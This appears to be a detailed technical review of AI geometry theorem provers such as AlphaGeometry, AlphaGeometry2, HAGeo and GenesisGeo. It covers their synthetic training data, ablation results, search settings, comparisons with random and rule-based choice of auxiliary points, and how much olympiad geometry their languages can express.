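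Chervonyi and colleagues list 17 cases in which such a comparison gives a locus theorem, and these produce 11 types of statement. The original generator couldn't make any of them, because it didn't record how points depend on each other's movement.

Other groups built their corpora entirely from problems that need auxiliary points. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, describes a geometry prover called Seed-Geometry. Its generator followed statistics from past olympiads, as TongGeometry's did, and found more than 230 million distinct problems in just over seven days. After processing, the data came to 38 billion tokens, or about 165 per problem.

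GenesisGeo's corpus has only 1 million problems, and some training sets are even smaller. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, a system that gradually made its training examples harder and used 13,000 of them, about 0.004% of the number used for AlphaGeometry2.

### The cost of an example

AlphaGeometry's generator used 7.2 million processor-hours, which is 48 minutes for each of the 9 million theorems with auxiliary points. GenesisGeo's generator used 1,400 thread-hours for its 1 million such problems, or about 5 seconds each, almost 600 times less.

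| System | Distinct theorems | With auxiliary points | Processor time per theorem with auxiliary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million | 9 million | 48 minutes |
| AlphaGeometry2 | about 300 million | about 150 million | not published |
| TongGeometry | 6.7 billion | all | 4 seconds |
| Seed-Geometry | over 230 million | all | not published |
| GenesisGeo | 1 million | all | 5 seconds |

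Better software explains much of the difference between AlphaGeometry and GenesisGeo. The engine is about 20 times faster and the grouped pruning about five times faster, which together could account for a factor of up to 100. Switching from exhaustive to greedy pruning also saved time, and the sampler may have helped too.

But the two processing times aren't fully comparable. A thread on a recent processor may do more work per second than one of AlphaGeometry's processors did. The 48 minutes also include the time spent on 91 million theorems without auxiliary points, which Trinh and colleagues also used for training. Dividing the total time among all 100 million theorems gives about 4 minutes each. GenesisGeo's strict filtering, on the other hand, raises its own time per theorem, because its generator spends time on conclusions that it then discards.

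The way of counting also makes a large difference. TongGeometry's search found an average of 95 conclusions for each combination of a figure and its auxiliary constructions, so it took 4 seconds per conclusion but more than 6 minutes per combination. A model that has to learn which points to add probably learns less from 95 conclusions that all need the same point in the same figure than from 95 different constructions.

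## What did the model learn from the auxiliary constructions?

Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on the 100 million theorems. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, with 12 layers and a vocabulary of only 757 tokens. It has 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting the layers that turn symbols into numbers and back. The largest model in the later AlphaGeometry2 had at least 3.3 billion parameters.

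Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in each example. Since each example contains a whole theorem, the model is trained to complete the statement, add any auxiliary points and carry out the proof, although AlphaGeometry uses it only to add auxiliary points.

Pretraining ran for 10 million steps on the full corpus, and fine-tuning ran for another million on the 9 million proofs with auxiliary points. Each step covered at least 256 sequences, so on average the model trained on each theorem at least 25 times in pretraining, and on each theorem with an auxiliary point at least 28 more times in fine-tuning. In the full corpus, 91% of the proofs go straight from the conclusion to a deduction, but every proof in the fine-tuning set starts with a construction, which is what the model has to write during a proof search.

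### From probabilities to a search

For each figure in the search, the model writes 32 possible next constructions. Beam search then ranks whole sequences of constructions by the probability the model gives them. Suppose one sequence starts with a midpoint (probability 0.2) and continues with the foot of a perpendicular (probability 0.1). Its score is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A sequence with probabilities 0.05 and 0.5 scores 0.025, so it ranks higher even though its first point was less likely. The score measures how typical the constructions are of the training data, not whether the engine has come closer to the conclusion.

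The first round starts with one figure and produces 32 suggestions. The second produces up to 32 × 32 = 1,024, and the program keeps the best 512 sequences (the beam size). Each later round produces up to 512 × 32 = 16,384. A search that uses all 16 rounds can produce about 230,000 suggestions for one problem. Four graphics processors ran the model for each problem, and a pool of 10,000 ordinary processors ran the engine for all 30 problems together.

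### Results on IMO-AG-30

Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with nine other methods on their 30 olympiad problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs in English | 0 |
| Full-angle method (a rule-based prover from 1996) | 2 |
| Gröbner bases (an algebraic method) | 4 |
| Deductive database (DD) alone | 7 |
| DD with human heuristics for adding points | 9 |
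| Wu's method, with a limit of 48 hours per problem | 10 |
| Full engine (DD and AR) | 14 |
| Full engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with human heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Of AlphaGeometry's 25 solutions, 14 need no language model, and seven of those come from adding algebraic reasoning (AR) to the deductive database. Together, the database and AR leave 16 problems unsolved. GPT-4's suggestions solve one of them, the human heuristics four, and the trained model 11. To match AlphaGeometry's computing time, the heuristics ran on 250 processors, which tried different sets of points for an hour and a half.

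GPT-4 received detailed instructions and worked examples so that it could write constructions in the right format. Its poor result is weak evidence about newer models. *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* presents InternGeometry as the first medallist-level geometry agent built on a large language model. InternGeometry proposes its own auxiliary constructions, but only after training on geometry problems.

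### Removing parts of the system

To find out what the model's success depended on, Trinh and colleagues weakened one part of the system at a time, a procedure called ablation.

| Version | Problems solved | Beyond the engine's 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 25 | 11 |
| No fine-tuning | 23 | 9 |
| No pretraining | 21 | 7 |
| 20% of the training data | 21 | 7 |
| 8 beams instead of 512 | 21 | 7 |
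| 2 rounds instead of 16 | 21 | 7 |

The version without pretraining still trained on all 9 million theorems with auxiliary points, and lacked only the 91 million proofs that add no points. Trinh and colleagues conclude from its result that learning to predict the engine's output makes the model better at choosing points, even though the engine does all the deduction at test time.

A plausible reason is that which points are useful depends on what the engine can already derive, and the 91 million other proofs are examples of such derivations. A model that has learned to continue them has probably learned which conclusions follow from which facts, and a useful point supplies a missing fact.

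But the version without pretraining also trained for fewer steps, one million instead of 11 million, so it may simply have been less well trained. It had already seen each of its examples at least 28 times, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A cleaner test would train a model for 11 million steps on the 9 million theorems alone.

Later work suggests that deductions in the training data may help but are not essential. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) train a language model to go directly from a problem to its auxiliary constructions, without the rest of the proof. They report results competitive with AlphaGeometry's on the same two test sets, using far less data and computing. However, their system has a different engine, and they fine-tuned an existing language model. A small network that starts from random parameters may need the deductions more.

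AlphaGeometry2 gives its models the engine's deductions directly. Before asking for a point, Chervonyi and colleagues add three lists of facts to the problem. In the altitude theorem, for an engine that can't prove it unaided, they would work like this:

| List | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts the engine can derive from the premises | ∠(AB, AC) = ∠(CH, BH) |
| Further facts it could derive if the conclusion were also given | ∠(AB, BC) = ∠(CH, AH) |
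| Further facts that hold in the drawing but that it can't derive either way | none in a figure this small, as far as one can tell |

The second list contains facts found by working backwards from the goal. Proving any of them might be a step towards the conclusion, so a point that connects the two lists is a natural candidate to add. The original model was given only the problem and the points added so far, and had to infer the rest.

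When trained on a fifth of the data, AlphaGeometry still solves seven problems that the engine can't solve alone, down from 11 with all the data, so the other 80 million theorems added four. With eight beams, a full search goes through at most 3,872 suggestions, less than 2% of the usual number. With two rounds, it goes through at most 1,056, less than 0.5% of the usual number, and AlphaGeometry still solves seven problems that the engine can't.

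A thousand suggestions is a small number compared with the possible constructions. A figure with ten points has up to 45 midpoints, 360 feet of perpendiculars, 630 intersections of two lines and 120 circumcentres. These four kinds of construction alone give up to 1,155 choices for the first added point and over a million for the first two. The model's thousand suggestions are far better than a thousand taken in order from a list of these choices would be, unless a large share of all constructions happen to work.

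The test with two rounds also shows that these seven problems need at most two added points. This matches the training data, where most theorems with auxiliary points have just one. AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 of 2015 adds three points, so a search with two rounds couldn't have found that solution.

### How precise is a test of 30 problems?

Most of these differences amount to only a few problems. Suppose the 21 problems solved without pretraining were all among the 25 that the full system solved. If the two versions were equally good, each of the other four problems would be equally likely to favour either version, and all four would favour the same version one time in eight. The two problems lost without fine-tuning would both favour the same version half the time. The evidence for fine-tuning is therefore very weak, and the evidence for pretraining is suggestive.

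AlphaGeometry's lead of seven problems over the human heuristics is less likely to be due to chance. If it solved every problem the heuristics did, two equally good systems would show such a lead only once in 64 comparisons. Chance doesn't explain the gain over the engine alone, because the engine gives the same result every time it runs, apart from small effects of the drawing.

The four scores of 21 are also not necessarily four separate findings of equal size. The same seven problems may still have been solved in each test because one or two common points are enough to solve them. In that case, all four tests mainly show that the remaining four problems are hard.

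Larger tests now exist, including a harder set of 409 problems that Duan and colleagues put together. Zhu and colleagues report that a later version of GenesisGeo solves 278 of these. It solves 29 of the 30 problems in the smaller set, which leaves almost no room to measure an improvement there. The statistical uncertainty is about 7 percentage points for AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30, and about 2 for 278 out of 409. Nobody appears to have repeated the original ablations on a set as large as the harder one.

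### How quickly the model becomes useful

Chervonyi and colleagues tracked AlphaGeometry2's score during training. Their test contains all 45 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, which became 50 because some had to be split in two. The engine alone solved 16 of the 50. After only 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, one model and the engine together solved 27. A fully trained system with a single search tree solved 38.

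The model adds 22 problems to the engine's score. Half of that gain came within the first 200 million tokens of training, and the other half took much longer. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of their models for 200 billion tokens or more, at least a thousand times as many. After 200 million tokens, a model has probably learned the grammar of the language and which constructions are common, but little about when an unusual one is needed. That may be enough to solve problems where an obvious midpoint or foot of a perpendicular completes the proof.

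Longer training and larger models kept lowering the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. Among models with 51 million, 176 million and 3.3 billion parameters, each larger model had a lower loss, both on synthetic theorems and on AlphaGeometry's own solutions to olympiad problems. Chervonyi and colleagues give two reasons why a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more solved problems. First, the loss covers every token of a proof, whereas the search uses only the auxiliary points. Second, the loss compares the model's output with one particular proof, so a model that proposes a different but equally good point gets a worse loss.

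### One suggestion is rarely enough

AlphaGeometry2 solves 26 of the 50 problems with the help of added points. The number it solves depends heavily on how often the program samples from the model.

| Use of the model | Problems solved beyond the engine's 16 |
|---|---|
| Most likely continuation only | 2 |
| 32 random samples, without a search tree | 9 |
| One search tree | 22 |
| Several search trees and models | 26 |

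Always taking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. A program can instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, two options with probabilities of 80% and 20% become about 94% and 6%. Chervonyi and colleagues settled on a temperature of 1 after finding that lower temperatures produced too many repeats of the same constructions and higher ones led to more and more errors in grammar.

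Repeated sampling can find useful constructions that greedy decoding misses. If the model gives a useful construction a probability of 5%, greedy decoding will miss it whenever something else ranks higher, but 32 samples will contain it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If the model gives it a probability of 1%, the chance is about 28%. If a proof needs two such constructions in succession, a tree search can keep the first and then sample 32 times for the second.

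The model therefore seems to have learned a broad distribution over useful points. Its first choice is usually wrong for an olympiad problem, but a helpful point is often among its more likely ones, and the engine can check which one works. Success after many samples doesn't prove learning by itself, because Duan and colleagues also solved more problems with more attempts when they placed points at random. The evidence of learning has to be how few attempts the model needs.

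Sampling more from one model eventually stops helping. With a single search tree, Chervonyi and colleagues got their best score using 128 beams, four rounds and 32 samples per figure, and larger numbers solved no more problems. The model presumably gives the points needed for the remaining problems such a low probability that the search drops them or never samples them.

Making the searches more varied helped when extra sampling did not. AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches in parallel, with different models and settings. One kind of search makes the model start its suggestions with each predicate equally often, so that it can't keep proposing the same kinds of point. When an added point doesn't solve the problem but lets the engine prove something new about the original figure, the program stores that fact for the other searches to use.

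### Changing the language made little difference

Chervonyi and colleagues trained the same network with vocabularies of a few thousand tokens made for geometry and with the 300,000-token vocabulary of a general language model. The number of olympiad problems solved was the same, even though each token in a geometry vocabulary has a complete meaning.

Chervonyi and colleagues translated the entire training set into English. For example, `coll a d g` became "a d g are collinear", and `cong d b d c` became "|d b| = |d c|". A model trained on this text did as well as one of the same size trained on the formal language. They had expected the stricter formal language to prevent mistakes and called the result somewhat surprising.

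*The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (Bordg, 2026) argues that the similar scores were to be expected, because the English version follows the formal one phrase by phrase. Both texts contain the same steps, worded differently, and a large enough network can learn either. This is a convincing explanation of the scores. Bordg also infers that the models' internal representations are essentially unchanged, but the experiment can't settle that, because two networks can solve the same number of problems in different ways. The English was also very regular, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn as much from the looser prose of human solutions.

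Earlier training in mathematics made little difference either. Chervonyi and colleagues took a 3.3-billion-parameter Gemini model already trained on public mathematical data and trained it further on their synthetic theorems. At first it predicted the geometry texts better than a model of the same size trained from scratch. After 200 billion tokens the two had the same loss, and they solved olympiad problems equally well. The model could evidently learn from the synthetic theorems whatever general mathematics could have contributed.

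Models that received a picture of the figure along with the text didn't solve more problems either. Chervonyi and colleagues suspect that olympiad diagrams are too crowded, and that the model loses spatial information when it cuts the image into patches. Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic about diagrams and trained their newer GenesisGeo model on both text and images, but a stronger engine also contributed to its high scores.

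Even so, the models with earlier mathematical training and those with pictures proposed slightly different points from the others, and adding them to the shared search raised the total. Models that each score around 38 can still differ in which points they prefer.

### Valid steps but no complete proofs

Since the model trains on whole proofs, it can also try to write one without the engine. Chervonyi and colleagues sampled 32 attempts for each olympiad problem. They checked each step by giving a fresh copy of the engine only the facts the step cited and the rule it named. A step counted as verified if the engine derived the stated result and the result also held in the drawing.

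The models made almost no grammatical errors, and the researchers counted most of their steps as valid. Small and large models did about equally well. But the count includes steps described as correct but unverified, where the cited facts and rule didn't yield the result. Such a step may state something true about the figure but give the wrong reason for it, which a grader wouldn't accept.

None of the models produced a complete proof. Even if each step had an independent 95% chance of being right, a 50-step proof would be entirely right only about 8% of the time. The auxiliary points come first, so a bad choice can make the rest of the proof useless however well the model reasons. In AlphaGeometry's search, a wrong point wastes only one run of the engine, so a model that can't complete a proof can still help by suggesting points.

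The high share of valid steps indicates that the models had learned much of the engine's deduction along with the constructions, as one would expect if practice in deduction helps them choose points. Chervonyi and colleagues take it as support for the idea that language models could eventually manage without tools like the engine, but the experiment does not support that broader conclusion.

### One added point in a 2024 problem

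Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad shows how much a single suggested construction can help. Triangle ABC has AB < AC < BC, and its incircle, the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides, has centre I. X and Y are points on BC, other than the corners, such that the line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch the incircle. Line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

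The midpoints make the problem difficult because simple angle chasing can't determine the angle KIL, which connects them to the incentre. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, a contestant would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 instead added a point E on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle, which creates two pairs of similar triangles.

| Similar triangles | Reason |
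|---|---|
| ABE and YBI | right angles at E and I, and BI halves the angle at B |
| ALE and IPC | LA = LE and PI = PC, and the angles at L and P both equal ∠ABC |

In the second pair, E makes the midpoint L useful by giving the engine the right-angled triangle AEB. L is the midpoint of that triangle's longest side, so it is equally far from A, B and E.

The rest of the proof compares lengths. One way is to start from the second pair, which gives AL : AE = IP : IC. Triangles AEI and CIX are also similar, with right angles at E and I, so AE : AI = IC : CX. Multiplying the two gives AL : AI = IP : CX, and IP can be replaced by PC. Since the angles LAI and PCX are both half of ∠BAC, triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP. A corresponding argument gives ∠AIK = ∠BYP. These two angles make up ∠KIL and are also the angles at X and Y in triangle XYP. The triangle's third angle is ∠YPX,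 so ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

AlphaGeometry2 found its solution 19 seconds after receiving the problem in formal language, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Joseph Myers, who had questioned the rigour of the first AlphaGeometry's proofs in the Lean chat, gave the solution all seven points.

Chervonyi and colleagues say that their experts see superhuman creativity in many of the system's solutions, including this one. Yet E is the foot of the perpendicular from A to BI, one of the most basic constructions in the training data. The difficulty lies in choosing it, because the nine named points in the problem allow up to 252 such feet, and the model could also have proposed a midpoint, intersection or circle instead.

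## Was the learned model needed?

Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with systems that had no neural network. The best of these solved 18 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, and AlphaGeometry solved 25. Other researchers have since closed that gap without training a model, first with algebra and later by adding auxiliary points at random.

### Wu's method on a laptop

In April 2024, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues challenged the need for a learned model in *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. They retested Wu's method, an algebraic method that turns the figure into polynomial equations and needs no auxiliary points. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems with a limit of 48 hours each. Sinha and colleagues translated 26 of the problems by hand for the geometry program JGEX, but could not express the other four in it. They solved 15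 of the 26 on a laptop with a limit of five minutes each, and 14 of those took less than five seconds.

AlphaGeometry's engine alone solved 14 problems, and adding Wu's method raised the total to 21. Five of the seven added problems were among the 11 that AlphaGeometry's model had added, so the other six of those 11 were solved only with the model. AlphaGeometry had not solved the remaining two that Wu's method added, Problem 3 of 2021 and half of Problem 1 of 2008, so the whole of AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved 27.

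This result made AlphaGeometry's lead over older methods look smaller. It doesn't show whether the model was good at choosing points, because Wu's method doesn't choose any.

### Random points

In December 2025, Duan and colleagues tested the choice of points directly. Their program first runs its engine on the original figure. If the engine doesn't reach the conclusion, the program adds six points one at a time, making each by applying a random construction to random objects in the figure. It then runs the engine once on the enlarged figure. If that fails, it starts again from the original figure with six new points, for up to 4,096 attempts.

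The engine alone solved 15 of the 30 problems, and adding random points raised this to 25. AlphaGeometry's published score is also 25, or 24 if its flawed proof from 2020 doesn't count.

Some rough arithmetic shows how random choice can work so well. Suppose that each of the 1,155 possible constructions counted earlier for a ten-point figure is equally likely to be chosen, and that only one particular set of points completes the proof.

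| Points the proof needs | Chance that one attempt includes them | Chance within 4,096 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.002% | about 9% |
| 3 | 0.000008% | about 0.03% |

Random search should therefore find nearly every proof that needs one added point and very few that need three. Most problems probably have several useful points, which raises the chance of finding a proof.

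### Points that lie on an extra line or circle

Duan and colleagues then replaced most of the blind guesses with rules, in a system called HAGeo. The rules favour points that lie, for no obvious reason, on some line or circle. The program finds them by calculating with the drawing's coordinates.

Take the triangle from the earlier sections, with A at (5, 12), B at (0, 0), C at (14, 0), and its altitudes meeting at H = (5, 3.75). The circle through the midpoints of the three sides has its centre at (6, 3.9375). The midpoint of AH, (5, 7.875), is the same distance from that centre as the other three midpoints, so it also lies on the circle. The definition of a midpoint doesn't guarantee this, so HAGeo would list the point as a candidate. The point also lies on the line AH, but that doesn't count because it follows from the definition.

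The rules cover these cases:

- a point where at least three lines or circles meet
- a midpoint or mirror image that lies on another line or circle
- the foot of a perpendicular that lies on a second line

Another rule adds a second name for an existing point if that point also lies on other lines or circles. This automates the proof method with X and X′ described earlier. In each of the six rounds, HAGeo lists the candidates and picks one at random. It also makes some purely random constructions.

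The drawing only affects which points the program tries. If the proof uses the fact that the midpoint of AH lies on the circle, the engine has to derive it using its rules.

HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. It also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads in under 20 seconds each. Duan and colleagues say the hand-written heuristics in the AlphaGeometry paper scored lower because they followed fixed patterns. One heuristic, for instance, applies whenever the figure already contains the midpoints of two segments AB and CD. It then adds the midpoint of AD, whether or not that point has any special property in the figure.

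### A larger and harder test

Duan and colleagues also tested these methods on HAGeo-409, their own set of 409 problems. To build it, they started with more than 2,000 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. GPT-4o translated them into a geometry language, people corrected the translations, and a program checked each conclusion numerically. They kept only problems that users of ShuZhiMi, a Chinese app for olympiad mathematics, had rated for difficulty. On the app's scale of 1 to 7, the average rating is 3.47 for HAGeo-409 and 2.85 for IMO-AG-30.

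Duan and colleagues tested random points and HAGeo with 2,048 attempts each per problem, which they considered roughly equal to the number of engine runs in AlphaGeometry's search. They also tried 8,192 attempts.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 | HAGeo, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
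| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 (43.3%) | 204 (49.9%) | 263 (64.3%) | 218 (53.3%) | 287 (70.2%) |

AlphaGeometry and random points solved the same number of problems at every difficulty level from 4 upwards, and random points solved more below that. The trained model therefore showed no advantage on hard problems, where one might expect it to be most useful because lucky guesses are rarer.

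### How much did the engine matter?

AlphaGeometry and the random search differed in more than how they chose points. AlphaGeometry ran with 16 beams instead of the original 512 and eight rounds instead of 16, but with 64 suggestions per figure instead of 32. These settings allow at most 7,232 suggestions per problem, compared with about 230,000 in the original search. Duan and colleagues had to cut the search because AlphaGeometry's engine is slow. At an average of 43 seconds per run, 7,232 runs take about 80 minutes on their 64-core machine, and their limit was 90 minutes.

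In Trinh and colleagues' own tests, reducing the search to eight beams lowered AlphaGeometry's score from 25 to 21 out of 30, or by 13 percentage points. A loss half that size would explain why AlphaGeometry finished 6.6 points behind random guessing on the larger set, but not why it finished 21 points behind HAGeo.

A wider search doesn't necessarily help if the time limit stays short. Zhu and colleagues gave AlphaGeometry 512 beams, four rounds and an hour per problem, and it solved only 112 of the 409. (They left out five problems that AlphaGeometry's language can't express.) If the engine ran at the same speed on their 64-core machine, it could check about 5,400 suggestions in an hour, enough for the first two rounds and about a quarter of the third. The same program scored 177 and 112 on almost the same problems, so neither score reliably measures what its model can do.

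The rival engine was over 20 times as fast, averaging 1.75 seconds to the other engine's 43. The comparison allowed each system a similar number of engine runs, so this speed didn't give it more attempts, but it did help it avoid timeouts. Duan and colleagues stopped any run after 60 seconds. The faster engine will rarely reach that limit, but the slower one often will, especially on the crowded figures of harder problems, and a good suggestion from the model is then wasted.

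A fast engine also makes it practical to add six points at once. Six points form 15 pairs, so 2,048 attempts can test more than 30,000 pairs. AlphaGeometry adds one point at a time, and each run in its second round tests one pair.

The rival engine also lets a proof use two names for one point, which AlphaGeometry's doesn't. *Newclid* reports a proof of Problem 1 of 2008 that uses four points chosen by a person, but AlphaGeometry's engine couldn't prove it even with the same points.

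So AlphaGeometry's tie with random points is poor evidence about the model. The model's suggestions may have been much better than chance, and the slower, weaker engine may have cancelled the advantage.

The comparison between HAGeo and random points doesn't have this problem, because both used the same engine and the same number of attempts. With 2,048 attempts each, HAGeo's rules solved 59 more problems than random points did. When random points had four times as many attempts, HAGeo still solved more, 263 to 218. Choosing points well therefore matters a lot, but the choice can come from a few rules about the drawing.

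### A model and rules on the same engine

Zhu and colleagues' February 2026 tests of GenesisGeo come closer to isolating the model's contribution. They combined their own engine with HAGeo's rules, and then with models trained on their synthetic theorems. They tested on the two sets already described and on 95 olympiad problems from Newclid's collection.

| How GenesisGeo chose the points | IMO-AG-30 | 95 problems | 409 problems |
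|---|---|---|---|
| No added points | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo's rules, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Model trained on text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Model trained on text and diagrams | 29 | 63 | 278 |

The text model and HAGeo's rules tied on the two larger sets, and the model that also took diagrams as input solved a few more problems. HAGeo's rules use the drawing too, since they depend on coordinates, so the text model was the only one of the three that didn't use it.

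Zhu and colleagues warn that the search budgets aren't directly comparable. The rules had up to 8,192 engine runs, with six points in each. The models had four rounds, with 32 suggestions per figure and 512 beams. That could take up to 33,824 runs if the engine checked every suggestion, but at most 1,568 if it checked only those the search kept. The models may therefore have had about four times as many runs as the rules, or only about a fifth as many. In the second case, the tie would be impressive for the text model.

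More attempts would hardly have helped the rules. Going from 2,048 attempts to 8,192 raised their score on the largest set from 264 to 270. Changing the engine made a bigger difference than replacing the rules with the better model, which gained eight problems. With the same rules and 8,192 attempts, Newclid's engine solved 249 of these problems and AlphaGeometry2's solved 231, which is 39 fewer than the best engine.

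The models would probably also beat random points on GenesisGeo's engine, since they did at least as well there as the rules, which clearly beat random points on Duan and colleagues' engine. This evidence is indirect, and the uncertain budgets make it hard to say how large the advantage would be.

### The case for learning

Systems with trained models still have the highest scores. AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, two more than HAGeo. On the set of 50 olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 and InternGeometry solved 44. InternGeometry, the agent in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, proposes statements as well as points, and revises its proposals after the engine checks them.

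A lead of two problems out of 30 could easily be luck. A better comparison combines two separate tests of AlphaGeometry2's engine. Zhu and colleagues ran it with HAGeo's rules and solved 25 of the 30 problems. Chervonyi and colleagues ran it with trained models and solved 28 in the configuration closest to the first AlphaGeometry's, and 30 with the full system. The engine was the same or nearly the same, since it solved 15 problems without added points in both tests. But the computing budgets differed, and Google DeepMind's was probably far larger.

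With its models, TongGeometry solved 82 more problems in the set of 225 than its engine did alone. Zhang and colleagues report that 76 of these came from the model that suggests constructions, and six from adding the model that estimates the remaining steps. They credit the second model with the two hardest problems in IMO-AG-30, Problem 6 of 2000 and Problem 6 of 2008. But they didn't test the same engine with random points, which may be enough to solve some of the 76.

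### Did those proofs need so many points?

Long constructions seem to be the clearest case where adding points at random can't match a learned model. Chervonyi and colleagues describe AlphaGeometry2's proof of G7, a problem proposed for the 2009 olympiad. In a triangle ABC with incentre I, the incentres of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB form an equilateral triangle, and the task is to prove that ABC is equilateral too. As far as they know, earlier solutions all used calculation or an argument by contradiction. AlphaGeometry2's proof uses angles and ratios, with 13 added points, nine of them centres of circles through three points of the figure. HAGeo never adds more than six points at once, so it could not have found this proof.

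A different proof with fewer points may exist, though, as it did for Problem 6 of 2008. In that problem, the lines containing the four sides of a quadrilateral ABCD all touch a circle with centre O. The diagonal AC divides the quadrilateral into two triangles, each with its own incircle. The task is to prove that the two outer common tangents of the incircles meet on the large circle. AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points. HAGeo's proof adds two, both feet of perpendiculars:

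- the foot from O to the line through C and the incentre of triangle ABC
- the foot from C to the line OB

Zhu and colleagues later presented a two-point proof that they believed to be new. Its two points are the same as HAGeo's, apart from their labels. In their proof, the second foot lies on the line through two of the points where the sides touch the large circle, which is the kind of coincidence HAGeo's rules favour.

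The number of added points in a proof is therefore only an upper limit on how many the problem needs. Removing unnecessary points from a 13-point proof won't produce a two-point proof that uses different points. The number also depends on the method. AlphaGeometry2 needed more than ten points for Problem 3 of 2021, and GenesisGeo's model still fails on it, but Wu's method solved it on a laptop without adding any points.

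### What a fair comparison would look like

A decisive experiment would change only the way the program chooses points. Every version would use the same engine, the same list of construction actions and the same time limit per run. Each would also get the same number of runs and add the same number of points in each.

Li and colleagues carried out part of this experiment in August 2026. Their engine, Euclidea, solved 16 of the 30 problems alone. It solved 17 with points suggested by either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older general-purpose models, and 22 with points from a model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems. All three models had the same 90-minute limit, so the training was clearly useful. But the experiment didn't include random points, which may be a stronger baseline than a general-purpose model. Random points added ten problems to the score of Duan and colleagues' engine,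 while each general-purpose model added only one to Euclidea's.

A full experiment could compare four ways of choosing points:

| Choice of points | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Every available construction equally likely | how far luck goes |
| Random, but with each kind of construction as common as in the training data | whether it is enough to know which constructions are popular |
| HAGeo's rules | how much a program can read from the drawing |
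| A trained model | whether learning adds anything further |

The second row matters because a model could beat uniform guessing just by learning that midpoints and feet of perpendiculars are often useful. Only beating the version in the second row would show that the model responds to the particular problem.

The experiment should also report scores for small and large numbers of runs, since random search can do as well as the model on easy problems if it has enough attempts. With only 32 runs per problem, adding random points would be unlikely to solve as many extra problems as AlphaGeometry2's models, which added nine with 32 samples.

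With 409 problems, even a modest advantage would be measurable. Suppose two methods differ on 40 problems, each solved by one method but not the other. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur only about twice in 100 experiments.

A comparison using equal numbers of engine runs would show whether the model chooses better points, but not whether it saves time. Suppose a model reduces the runs needed for a problem from 2,000 to 100. With AlphaGeometry's original engine, at 43 seconds per run, this saves almost 23 hours of processor time. With Duan and colleagues' engine, at 1.75 seconds per run, it saves 55 minutes, minus the time spent running the model.

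## How far does the method reach within geometry?

AlphaGeometry can fail either because its language cannot state the problem or because it finds no proof. Both limits also affect the training data, because the generator writes its theorems in the same language and proves them with the same engine.

### Three figures for coverage

Trinh and colleagues report that the original language covers 75% of olympiad geometry, while Chervonyi and colleagues report 66%. The figures differ because the two groups counted different problems. Trinh and colleagues left out combinatorial geometry, and the 30 problems they could express were 75% of the rest, which implies a pool of about 40. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 75% as the share of all IMO geometry problems, without mentioning the exclusion.) Chervonyi and colleagues counted every geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, the set of 50 described earlier,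 of which the original language can express 33. Their pool is larger by about ten problems, but the number the language can express is higher by only about three.

AlphaGeometry2's language covers 44 of the 50, or 88%. It gained the following kinds of statement:

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions that ask for a value | "Find the angle between AB and CD", written `acompute a b c d` |
| Linear equations between lengths | AB + AC = 2BC, written `distseq a b a c b c 1 1 -2` |
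| Linear equations between angles | ∠CHS − ∠CSB = 90°, a premise of Problem 3 of 2014 |
| Points that must meet three or more conditions | an incentre I with IA = 2IB |
| Statements about moving points | when A moves, H stays on a fixed circle |

The 50 problems make it possible to separate the two limits:

| System | Could not be stated | Stated but not solved | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 17 | 6 | 27 |
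| AlphaGeometry2 | 6 | 2 | 42 |

AlphaGeometry2 solved 15 more problems than its predecessor. Its new language could express 11 more problems, and AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve at most two of those. So at least nine of the 15 were problems that the first system couldn't have attempted.

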